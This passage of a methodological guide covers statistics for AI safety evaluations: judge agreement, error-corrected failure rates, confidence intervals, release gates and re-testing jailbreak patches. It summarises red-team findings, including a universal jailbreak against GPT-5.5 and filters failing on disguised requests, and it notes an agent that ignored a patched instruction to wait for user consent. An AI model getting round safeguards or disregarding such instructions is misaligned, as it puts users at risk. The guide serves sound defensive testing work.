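A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, both labelled 2,496 answers to harmful requests:

| | Second judge: attack worked | Second judge: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge: attack worked | 523 | 611 |
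| Main judge: attack failed | 29 | 1,333 |

The main judge and the second judge agreed on 1,856 answers, or 74%. The main judge marked 45% of the answers as successful attacks and the second judge marked 22%, so they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.74 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), which comes to 0.46 when calculated from the unrounded figures. A third judge, Llama Guard 4, reached only 0.40 with the main judge. Agreement was much higher, at 0.90, on whether models had wrongly refused harmless requests.

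The main judge found 1,134 successful attacks and the second judge found 552 in the same set of answers. Neuwinger and colleagues had deliberately included extra answers that the main judge had flagged, so neither number estimates how often attacks succeed in general. But a team that changed judges between versions could halve or double its measured failure rate without changing the system. The researchers attribute almost all the disagreement to the main judge being stricter, since it counted partial help and information with both harmful and harmless uses as successful attacks. Most of their main comparisons between models had the same direction under the other judges.

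Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, and two judges can make the same mistake. To measure accuracy, the team needs people to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. It should then calculate the false-alarm rate among the answers people called safe and the miss rate among those they called unsafe. Overall agreement is not enough, because if 95% of the answers are safe, a judge that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time while missing every unsafe answer.

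### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

If the team knows its judge's error rates, it can estimate what the failure rate would have been with a perfect judge. Let f be the true failure rate, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The judge will catch a share 1 − m of the true failures and wrongly flag a share a of the safe answers, so the reported failure rate r will on average be

r = f(1 − m) + (1 − f)a

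Solving for f gives the correction:

f = (r − a) / (1 − a − m)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, but writes it for correct answers rather than failures. The correction comes from a 1978 method for medical screening tests.

Version A failed 4 of 40 cases, so r is 10%. If the judge has a false-alarm rate of 3% and a miss rate of 20%, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03 − 0.20), or about 9.1%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. With this judge, the reported rate is too high on average when the true rate is below about 13%, and too low when it is above. If version A had passed all 40 cases, the formula would give a negative rate, which the team would have to report as zero.

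The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of a and m. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with an unlimited number of test answers, they needed about 200 human labels to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. Unsafe answers are also scarce in a small suite. Version A produced about four, far too few to estimate a miss rate, so the team would have to add unsafe answers from older versions or other tests.

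Reusing error rates from one version to the next can be risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines comparisons that apply a single set of error rates to both models. This works if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. If they differ, the correction divides the resulting bias by 1 − a − m, so a poor judge magnifies it. For answers to biology questions, one judge's value of 1 − a − m was 0.38 with one model and only 0.09 with another. In that subject, a corrected comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate.

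Fiedler's data concern answers to exam questions, not refusals, but a patch could cause the same problem. If version B refuses in a new style or gives more partial answers than version A, the judge may make different mistakes on its answers. The team should therefore have people label answers from both versions before correcting the difference in their scores for the judge's mistakes.

A corrected rate also doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. If the true failure rate were 2%, only 35% of the failures reported by a judge with the same error rates would be real. A person should read the answer before a single reported severe failure blocks a release.

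With one attempt per case, the invented team can have a person read all 40 answers and avoid the correction. With 15 attempts per case there are 600 answers, so the team might read every reported failure and a random sample of the passes. If it checked only the reported failures, it would remove false alarms but leave the failures the judge missed, making the system look safer than it is.

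## Reading the pass rate and setting the release rule

Once the invented team trusts its verdicts, it has to decide what 36 passes out of 40 mean for version A. It may want to know how version A performs on these 40 cases or on similar attacks. The best estimate is 90% for both, but it is less certain for similar attacks, and the team can make that estimate only if the 40 cases are a sample from a larger set of attacks.

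### Two questions about one score

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. If the team could run its 40 cases indefinitely, it would know version A's benchmark accuracy exactly but would still be unsure of the generalized accuracy, because another 40 attacks might have been easier or harder to resist.

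Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty into the same two parts. Suppose n cases are a random sample and the team tries each one K times. The variance of the overall pass rate is then

(variance between cases + average variance within a case / K) / n

Variance between cases reflects how much their true pass rates differ, while variance within a case reflects how much the verdict changes from one attempt to the next.

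If version A scored 36 because four cases always fail, all the variance is between cases, whereas if every case fails 10% of the time, all of it is within cases. With one attempt per case, the *standard error* (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is 4.7 percentage points either way. Making 15 attempts per case would cut it to 1.2 points if every case fails 10% of the time, but would leave it at 4.7 points if the same four cases always fail, because extra attempts don't reduce the error that comes from having too few cases.

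The usual interval around a pass rate covers both kinds of variance, so it applies to attacks in general only if the cases are a random sample of them, which a suite built from past failures is not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that even a perfect score puts no limit on the rate of harm in use without some assumption linking the test prompts to real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts' average similarity in meaning was 0.19 to one another but only 0.055 to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

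To get a proper sample, the team could collect several hundred attacks and choose 40 at random. The interval would then describe version A's performance on that collection. Without such a collection, an interval is only a rough guide to how much a score based on 40 results can vary.

The distinction also affects comparisons between versions. NIST found pairs of language models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, a team may have good evidence that a new version does better on the team's suite but little evidence that it resists other attacks better.

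### An interval for 36 of 40

Miller's formula for a 95% confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 36 passes out of 40, this gives 80.7% to 99.3%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but 40 results are too few for that when the pass rate is near 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true pass rates. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of evaluations. With 100 questions, intervals from the standard formula contained it in 92.5%, and the share was lower with fewer questions. The formula also fails at high scores. For 39 of 40, the interval extends above 100%, and for 40 of 40 it shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails.

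Bowyer and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval* for simple pass rates. If p is the observed pass rate, n the number of cases and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For version A, p is 0.9 and n is 40. The formula becomes (0.948 ± 0.105) / 1.096, which gives an interval of about 77% to 96%.

| Cases passed | Standard formula | Wilson interval |
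|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 80.7% to 99.3% | 76.9% to 96.0% |
| 38 of 40 | 88.2% to 101.8% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| 39 of 40 | 92.7% to 102.3% | 87.1% to 99.6% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91.2% to 100% |

The Wilson intervals for 36 and 40 passes overlap, so a system with a true pass rate of 93% could plausibly produce either score. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval based on the initial assumption that every pass rate is equally likely. For 36 of 40, the two intervals match to the nearest percentage point.

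Miller considers the central limit theorem suitable for evaluations with many questions, and suggests that new ones contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues object to using it on small, specialised sets. A team with 40 cases should therefore use the Wilson interval, but Miller's advice about related cases and paired comparisons still applies.

### When every case passes

After a perfect score, the team needs an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

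f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For 40 cases, this gives an upper bound of 7.2%. A system that fails on one attack in 14 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 40. The *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3/n, or 7.5% here. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The team would need 299 cases without a failure to get the bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to get it down to 0.1%. Kaur concludes that test sets of a few hundred prompts can provide useful information about common failures but very little about rare, catastrophic ones. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts would get a perfect score 95% of the time on a test set of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench.

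If a team runs the same 40 cases eight times and none of the 320 attempts fails, it has good evidence about those 40 attacks but hardly any more about others than a single run would give. Reports don't always make clear whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites the safety report for Anthropic's Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, so these figures give a failure rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience, because Anthropic didn't give the number of harmful responses.

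A failure rate of "0%" with no count is even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that such a figure may have been rounded down from a rate above zero. The invented team should write "0 failures in 40 cases, one attempt each".

### Cases that share a source

All these calculations treat the cases as independent. Cases that reword one attack tend to pass or fail together, so five of them provide less information than five separate attacks would. A common correction divides the number of cases by the *design effect*:

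effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of cases per source, and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect in mathematics and programming tests. When 100 mathematics problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. In the programming test, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

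The value of ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.037 for the software projects. If the invented team's suite had eight families of five attacks, its 40 cases would provide as much information as about 35 independent cases with a ρ of 0.037, but only 10 with a ρ of 0.74. With 10 independent cases, the interval for a 90% pass rate would widen to roughly 60% to 98%. Qiu didn't test attacks, but rewordings of one jailbreak seem more like variants of a mathematics template than like different tasks from one software project.

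A suite with only a few sources can't provide a good estimate of ρ by itself. Qiu got useful estimates from other systems' earlier results, and a team could try the same with results from old versions of its product. The simpler remedy is to draw the cases from as many kinds of attack as possible.

### How often a gate makes the wrong decision

A 95% threshold is a natural choice for a release gate. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for applications built on language models. The gate requires a safety pass rate of at least 95%, along with other criteria. For the invented team, that rate means passing at least 38 of 40 tests.

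If the cases are independent, each has the same pass rate, and the judge makes no mistakes, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. A system gets through the gate if it has zero, one or two failures. For a system with a true pass rate of 95%, the chances of these outcomes are 12.9%, 27.1% and 27.8%, which add up to about 68%. The gate would block this system 32% of the time, even though its true pass rate meets the threshold.

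| True pass rate | Gets through in one run | Gets through at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 85% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 90% | 22.3% | 53.1% |
| 95% | 67.7% | 96.6% |
| 98% | 95.4% | over 99.9% |

The gate reliably stops an 80% system and usually admits a 98% one. Between those rates, the decision depends heavily on luck. A 90% system, which fails twice as often as a 95% one, gets through 22% of the time.

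Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. If the team required 40 of 40, a 90% system would pass just 1.5% of the time, but the gate would block a 95% system 87% of the time. Holding both errors near 5% would take roughly 300 independent cases. The team should work out these error rates before adopting a threshold, because "at least 95%" is much less exact than it sounds with only 40 cases.

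### Re-running until the suite passes

A team that misses the threshold by one case will be tempted to run the suite again. If it may run the suite three times and keep the best result, a system with a true pass rate of 90% will meet the threshold 53% of the time instead of 22%, and with five runs, 72% of the time. The written threshold is still 38 of 40, but it is much weaker in practice. A team that tests many patches and keeps the one with the best score benefits from luck in a similar way.

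How much re-running helps depends on how the failures are spread across cases. If the same four cases always fail, version A will never reach 38. If eight cases fail half the time and the other 32 never fail, the average pass rate is still 90%, but the chance of reaching 38 is 14% in one run and 37% in at least one of three. The 53% applies when every case has the same 10% chance of failure.

Extra runs help if the team plans them in advance and counts them all. For example, it could schedule three full runs and require 112 safe attempts out of 120. Under the same assumptions, this rule would block a 95% system 15% of the time and admit a 90% system 14% of the time. Both error rates are much lower than with a single run, and the rule takes the same work as three separate tries. The gain applies only to performance on these 40 cases, because the team still hasn't tested any other attacks.

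Some runs do need repeating, for instance when a test server crashes. The team should define an invalid run before it sees any results, and keep a record of every run it discards. It also needs a rule for cases with no clear verdict. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method for business agents in which teams count an inconclusive verdict as a failure for safety rules. For other quality rules, they leave it out of the pass rate and report it separately.

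### Choosing among release rules

An overall threshold is easy to understand, but it treats all failures alike. The pass rate is 38 of 40 whether the two failures are mild or leak customer data. Song describes a release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but also introduces a 4% regression on a compliance rule, such as a ban on leaking personal data.

Many teams therefore add a rule that no severe case may fail. Song's method requires a 100% pass rate over repeated attempts for safety rules and at least 95% for ordinary quality rules. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, in which certain critical failures block a release whatever the overall score.

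This rule has error rates too. Suppose 10 of the invented team's 40 cases are severe and each fails 1% of the time. The rule would block the release 10% of the time with one attempt per case, and 78% of the time with 15 attempts per case. A severe case that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single attempt. Even if all 10 severe cases pass, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar attacks is 26%. The rule is meant to stop the team from releasing a version with a severe failure it already knows about, but it can't show that severe failures are rare.

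A team may instead require each version to be no worse than the last. This avoids choosing an absolute threshold, but it compares two uncertain scores. Zeloni and colleagues simulated a rule that released a new version if its pass rate was no more than 3 percentage points below the old one's. With 50 cases, the rule released 38% of versions whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points. It also held back 32% of versions that hadn't changed.

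Their own gate estimates the probability that the true pass rate has fallen by more than 3 points, and sends doubtful results to a person. With 50 cases, its stricter setting released 35% of the worse versions and held back 39% of the unchanged ones. Better statistics helped little with so few cases, and even with 200, the gate released 22% of the worse versions. However, the simulation drew results for the old and new versions separately, so it didn't use the extra information available from testing both on identical cases.

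A rule that compares each version only with the last one also permits gradual decline. If the invented team allows each release to lose one case, the score could fall from 36 to 31 in five releases without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version as well prevents this.

Any of these gates will sometimes block a good version, so the team needs a way to make exceptions. In the system Zeloni and colleagues describe, every outcome other than approval comes with reasons and goes to a human reviewer. A written exception should name the person who accepts the risk, list the failed cases, justify the release, and set a date for reviewing the decision. Naming a person matters because a group under deadline pressure can easily approve something that no member would sign alone. If most releases need exceptions, the team should change the gate or take the failures more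 seriously.

A sensible release rule for the invented team would require no severe failures and at least 38 passes overall, with a written exception for any version that falls short. Version A doesn't meet the overall threshold, so it would need an exception. Version B has no full result to compare with the threshold. Zeloni and colleagues never let missing evidence count as a pass. Under such a rule, version B would at best go to a reviewer, because nobody ran 36 of the cases on it.

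### Comparing two full runs

Suppose the team finds time for a full run of version B. Three of the four original failures now pass, as before, but two cases that version A passed now fail:

| | Version B passes | Version B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version A passes | 34 | 2 |
| Version A fails | 3 | 1 |

Version A scored 36 and version B scored 37. Because both versions were tested on the same cases, the team can compare them case by case. The result was the same for 35 cases, so only the five that changed help show which version is better. *McNemar's test* uses just these five.

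The test assumes that neither version is better, so a changed case is equally likely to be an improvement or a regression. It then calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers often call a result statistically significant when it is below 5%. A split of three to two is as even as five changes can be, so its p-value is 100%. The result gives no reason to think that version B is better or worse overall.

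If all n changes go in the same direction, the calculation is short. The chance that n fair coin tosses all come up heads is 1/2<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that they all match, heads or tails, is twice that.

| Changed cases, all in one direction | p-value, either direction | p-value, regressions only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 1.6% |

A test for differences in either direction therefore needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. If one case changes the other way, the team needs at least eight in the original direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version that tests only for regressions and needs just five changes. A team must choose between the two versions before seeing the results, because switching afterwards would double the rate of false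 alarms. With so few changes, it should also use this exact calculation rather than the approximate formula in many textbooks. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the exact test when fewer than 25 items have changed.

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. If version B failed six cases that version A passed, and passed none that A failed, the scores would be 36 for A and 30 for B. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 3.1%, compared with about 7% for a standard test that ignored the pairing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated that, in 40 comparisons between language models on real data, the paired test needed fewer items than the usual unpaired formula, by a median factor of 2.15.

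Even so, 40 cases are seldom enough. Version A failed only four, and a new version that fixed all four and broke nothing would have a p-value of 12.5%. With one attempt per case, therefore, no improvement on version A could be statistically significant on this suite. Regressions are also easy to miss. If a new version had a 10% chance of breaking each of version A's 36 passes and fixed nothing, it would reach the six regressions needed for significance only about 15% of the time. A result that isn't significant therefore doesn't show that a new version is as safe as the old one.

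Some cases change only because results vary between runs. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on about 25,000 test questions, 1.3% of the scores changed, about equally in both directions, and the test correctly found no decline. When they stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision, 9% of the scores changed and accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points. The test detected this small fall easily because more than 2,000 scores had changed.

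With several attempts per case, the team should calculate the share of safe attempts for each case on each version and analyse the 40 per-case differences, as Miller recommends. It shouldn't enter every attempt into McNemar's test as a separate case. If a severe case goes from pass to fail, the team should investigate it whatever the p-value for the whole suite, starting by running that case more times on both versions.

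### OpenAI's August 2026 decision

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of GPT-5.6, although one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done worse on a safety test. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, Sol did about as well as its predecessor except on self-harm, where it did worse by a statistically significant margin.

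OpenAI weighed this against online experiments, in which it found no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring these areas and investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed.

It is reasonable to give weight to the online results. The self-harm test uses deliberately difficult cases, so its error rates don't represent average traffic. OpenAI's other content tests leave out the safeguards around the model, and if the self-harm test did too, those safeguards could explain part of the disagreement. Chance could also be a factor, since three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant difference about 14% of the time even if nothing had changed.

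But the regression is hard to dismiss. If some of the cases came from GPT-5.5 Instant's own failures, the test favoured the replacement, which still did worse. The online experiments may also have missed a real increase, because serious failures are rare in ordinary use. If unsafe replies about self-harm occurred in 1 in 10,000 conversations and the new model doubled that rate, a trial would need roughly 235,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT has enough users for a trial of that size, but OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations it compared or how large an increase it could have detected.

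A strict rule that no safety score may fall significantly would have blocked this release. OpenAI in effect made an exception and published the regression, the evidence in favor of release, and a plan to monitor the model. It didn't name the person who accepted the risk or say what rate of unsafe replies would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model.

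## Testing whether a patch fixed the failed cases

Version B passed three of the four cases that version A had failed, but the patch may not be the reason. The invented team chose those four cases because they had failed once, and a case picked for that reason will often pass the next time, even if nobody has changed the system.

### Why failed cases often pass on a re-run

Suppose version A's 40 cases fall into three groups with different failure probabilities:

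| Cases | Failure probability | Average failures in one run | Average number of those that pass when re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 40 | | 4 | 2.8 |

One run produces four failures on average, which matches the team's result. About two come from the weak cases and two from cases that usually pass. If the team re-runs the failures on the same unpatched system, half of the weak cases and 90% of the others will pass on average, or about 2.8 in all. When a run has exactly four failures, there is a 63% chance that at least three of them will pass on the re-run and a 22% chance that all four will. The team should therefore expect about three of four failed cases to pass on a re-run even without a patch.

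Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, which is unrelated to software regressions. When people select something for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, its next result tends to be closer to its average. Likewise, about 2.8 of the cases that passed the first time would fail on a second run, but the team misses those failures because it re-runs only the cases that failed. A second full run would still average 36 passes. Adding the re-run passes to the original ones would give an average of 38.8, which is above the team's threshold of 38, without any improvement in the system.

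If the same four cases always failed on version A, three of them passing on version B would be strong evidence that the patch worked. But after a single failure, developers may be unable to tell a real defect from a sampling artefact or a problem in the test environment (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

### Repeating the failed cases on both versions

To separate the effect of the patch from luck, the team needs to know how often each case fails with and without it:

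1. Keep a working copy of version A, and choose the number of attempts before seeing any results.
2. Run each failed case that many times on version A. Leave out the original failure, because it is the reason the case was selected.
3. Run each case the same number of times on version B, with the same judge, tools and settings, so that only the patch differs.
4. Compare the numbers of failures, one case at a time.

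Including the original failure would make version A look worse than it is. If a case fails 10% of the time and the team adds that failure to ten new attempts, the measured failure rate would average 18%. Alternating between the two versions also helps, so that a slow server or a changed search result affects both.

Suppose a case fails 5 of 10 attempts on version A and 0 of 10 on version B. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the patch made no difference. There are 15,504 ways to place five failures among 20 attempts, and in 252 of them (1.6%) all five fall on version A. All five are equally likely to fall on version B, so the two-sided p-value is 3.3%. McNemar's test doesn't apply because it requires paired results, and the attempts on version A aren't paired with those on version B.

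With ten attempts at each case on each version, the team might get these results:

| Case | Failures on version A | Failures on version B | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.001% |
| 38 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3.3% |
| 39 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| 40 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 100% |

The patch clearly helped with case 37 and did little or nothing for case 40. Case 39 may never have needed a patch, since it rarely fails on version A. In the original re-test, which ran each case once, cases 37 and 39 looked equally fixed.

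The evidence for a change in case 38 is weaker than it looks from the p-value alone. If the patch did nothing and the team tested four cases at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly finding a change in at least one could be as high as 19%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for regression-testing AI agents, corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure. With four cases, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.25%, the next below 1.7%, and so on. The result for case 37 easily meets this standard, but the result for case 38 does not. If the team had planned 20 attempts per version for case 38, and version A had failed ten while version B failed none, the p-value would have been 0.04%.

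Bhardwaj's method also allows a verdict of "inconclusive". A test that finds no significant regression passes only if it had enough attempts to detect a regression that mattered. The same reasoning applies to patches, so the team should record case 39 as inconclusive, not fixed, because ten attempts per version could not have shown an improvement on a case that fails so rarely.

### Rare failures need many more attempts

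Even without a patch, a case that failed 10% of the time on version A would pass ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and 29 in a row just under 5% of the time. The team therefore needs 29 straight passes on version B for evidence of improvement at the 5% level.

That calculation assumes the team already knows the old rate. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 60 attempts on each. Six failures in 60 on version A and none in 60 on version B would give a two-sided p-value of 2.7%.

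Evidence that a patch reduced failures does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Case 38 fell from five failures to none, but after ten passes the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 attempts without a failure. Doing this for all four cases would take 236 attempts on version B, almost six times as many as a full run with one attempt per case. The team may reasonably reserve that effort for severe cases.

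If a case must pass every re-run, the team can save some work by stopping at the first failure. A case that still fails half the time will need about two attempts on average. Stopping early doesn't make a bad patch more likely to pass, as long as the team doesn't restart the test after a failure.

Some evaluations of software fixes use ten repeated runs as a standard. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluation of security patches written by AI agents. The researchers rebuild the program with the patch, then run each input known to trigger the flaw ten times and require that the flaw cause no crashes. They repeat the runs because some flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally. Ten runs will usually catch a flaw that appears half the time but often miss one that appears one time in ten. The researchers then run the project's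 existing tests, followed by a test that its developers wrote for the flaw.

### Testing patches to agents

An agent may fail after a long series of model calls and tool results that seldom recurs in the same form. *Chronicle* (2026) therefore argues for tests in which a developer changes one component of a recorded run and keeps everything else fixed. This can show whether the patch changes the decision that went wrong. But the patched version might never have reached that point on its own, or might have had different information when it did, so the team should also repeat the whole task from the start.

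*SkillSecurer* (2026) reports before-and-after counts for patches to agent "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Across five skills with six runs each, unsafe behaviour occurred in 13 of 30 runs before patching and 3 of 30 afterwards. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.7% if the runs are independent, but runs that share a skill or a model are probably related. The evidence for a single skill is much weaker. For example, one skill failed in 5 of six runs before patching and 2 of six afterwards, which gives a p-value of 24%.

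Somebody should read the transcripts as well as count the results, as the three remaining failures show. One patch told the agent to display a risk warning and wait for the user's consent, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored the instruction. In another skill, the researchers had put the new prohibition in the troubleshooting section, and two models ran the script right after loading the skill, without referring to that section. The first patch needs a control that the model can't ignore, but the second might only need the prohibition moved to another part of the file.

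The team also has to test the version that users will get. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. The institute couldn't verify the final configuration because the deployed version had a configuration problem, so its tests did not show whether the updates had worked.

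### The exact input, the technique and the weakness

"Fixed" can mean three different things. Suppose that in case 37, a customer falsely claims to work for the shop and obtains another customer's phone number. The patch might do any of the following:

| What the patch fixes | Result for case 37 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The exact input | The assistant refuses this message | Repeated attempts at the same case |
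| The technique | The assistant refuses personal data to anyone who makes a false claim of authority | New wordings and requests for other kinds of personal data |
| The underlying weakness | No unverified statement can unlock another customer's data | Different techniques aimed at the same data, and tests of the access controls |

A filter that searches for the phrase "I work for the shop" might block only attacks that use those exact words. Retraining the model on many false claims of authority might help it resist other versions of the attack. Changing the order-lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's data prevents the assistant from getting other customers' data through that tool, and the team can check much of this change with ordinary software tests. The assistant might still reveal personal data that it received another way.

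A safeguard that works on one form of a request can fail badly on another. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard, a filter that blocks unsafe messages, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests and on three disguised forms of them. The filter blocked 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones. A patch tested only on the original wording could also fail on disguised forms of the same request.

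Developers don't always try to fix the underlying weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic individually patched some of the weaknesses they found. But when the testers developed a *universal jailbreak*, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the "underlying vulnerability class". The testers had access to successive versions of the safeguards, so they could look for new ways around the changes. The announcement also says the testers had recently used an automated system to produce another universal jailbreak.

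A narrow patch can still be worthwhile, for instance as a stopgap while developers work on a broader one. But the team should describe it as a fix for only that input or technique, and keep the wider weakness on its list of open problems.

### Variants written by somebody else

To find out how much a patch fixes beyond the failed case, the team needs *variants*, which are new test inputs derived from that case. Some should keep the request but change its wording, spelling or language. Others should use the same technique for a different harmful request. The team should run the variants on the versions from before and after the patch, and report the results separately from those for the 40 cases.

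Someone who hasn't worked on the patch should write the variants, because its developers tend to think of variations it already covers. If the developers used a language model to write training examples, variants generated with the same model and prompt would also make an easy test. The developers shouldn't see the variants until the patch is finished, and a revised patch should be tested on new ones.

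*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how patches generalise, tested defences that developers could update after seeing a few successful attacks. The researchers used six kinds of attack and gave each defence one or a few examples of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per kind to help update the defence. The researchers tested the updated defences on new attacks of the same kinds, on altered versions the defences hadn't seen, and on ordinary user requests. The harmful requests differed between training and each of the two attack tests, so a defence couldn't succeed by memorising them.

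The best defence, an input filter retrained on one example of each kind of attack, reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% on altered versions. Filters that searched for text patterns also did well on the familiar attacks, but lost more of their effect on the altered ones. A team that tested only familiar attacks might have considered the two methods almost equally good.

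Without the imitations, attacks on the retrained filter succeeded about 12% of the time across the two tests combined, compared with 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. The models in the study are now old. A determined attacker could also design attacks around the updated filter, and the researchers acknowledged they hadn't tested this.

### Variants need a before test too

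In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed test around individual failures. For each model, they collected 50 prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from it. A language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each prompt: ten paraphrases, two translations, six versions with changed punctuation, spelling or grammar, and one with upper and lower case swapped. It also wrote ten similar but harmless prompts, five that kept the structure of the original request and five that reused its alarming words.

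The researchers tested four methods of changing a model's internal signals while it runs, without retraining it. The table shows the ranges across the four small open models in their main experiment:

| | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the original prompt and harmful variants | 18% to 40% | 59% to 96% |
| Answered the harmless neighbours | 97% to 99% | 28% to 96% |

Before any patch, the models refused between 18% and 40% of the original prompts and their variants, although the researchers had chosen the originals because they worked. A small change of wording was sometimes enough to make an attack fail. If the invented team wrote ten variants of case 37 and version B refused four of them, the patch might have caused none of those refusals. Running the variants on version A first would show how many it already refused.

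Models that refused more harmful prompts after a patch often answered fewer harmless ones. With one method, the share of harmful prompts that Gemma 4B refused rose from 18% to 87%, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell from 99% to 28%. A general test of ability can miss this damage. Another method lowered the same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only half a percentage point, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 22 points.

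These patches act inside the model, so a new filter or system prompt may have different side effects. Canesse and colleagues also scored refusals rather than harm, so a useless but harmless answer to a harmful prompt counted as a failure. Still, any team can easily write harmless neighbours like theirs. For case 37, these might include a shop employee asking how to update their own phone number, or a customer asking what the shop does with people's phone numbers.

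In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested a patch made of a short learned prefix that steers a model towards safer answers. To measure its effect on toxic language, they generated 25 responses to each held-out prompt and recorded the worst one, then repeated the test with prompts from a second dataset. They also tested the unpatched model with the plain instruction "Generate safe responses." The instruction helped only slightly and the patch helped much more, so the improvement didn't come simply from adding a safety message. If the instruction had worked as well, the developers wouldn't have needed the more complicated patch.

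### One patch after another in a live product

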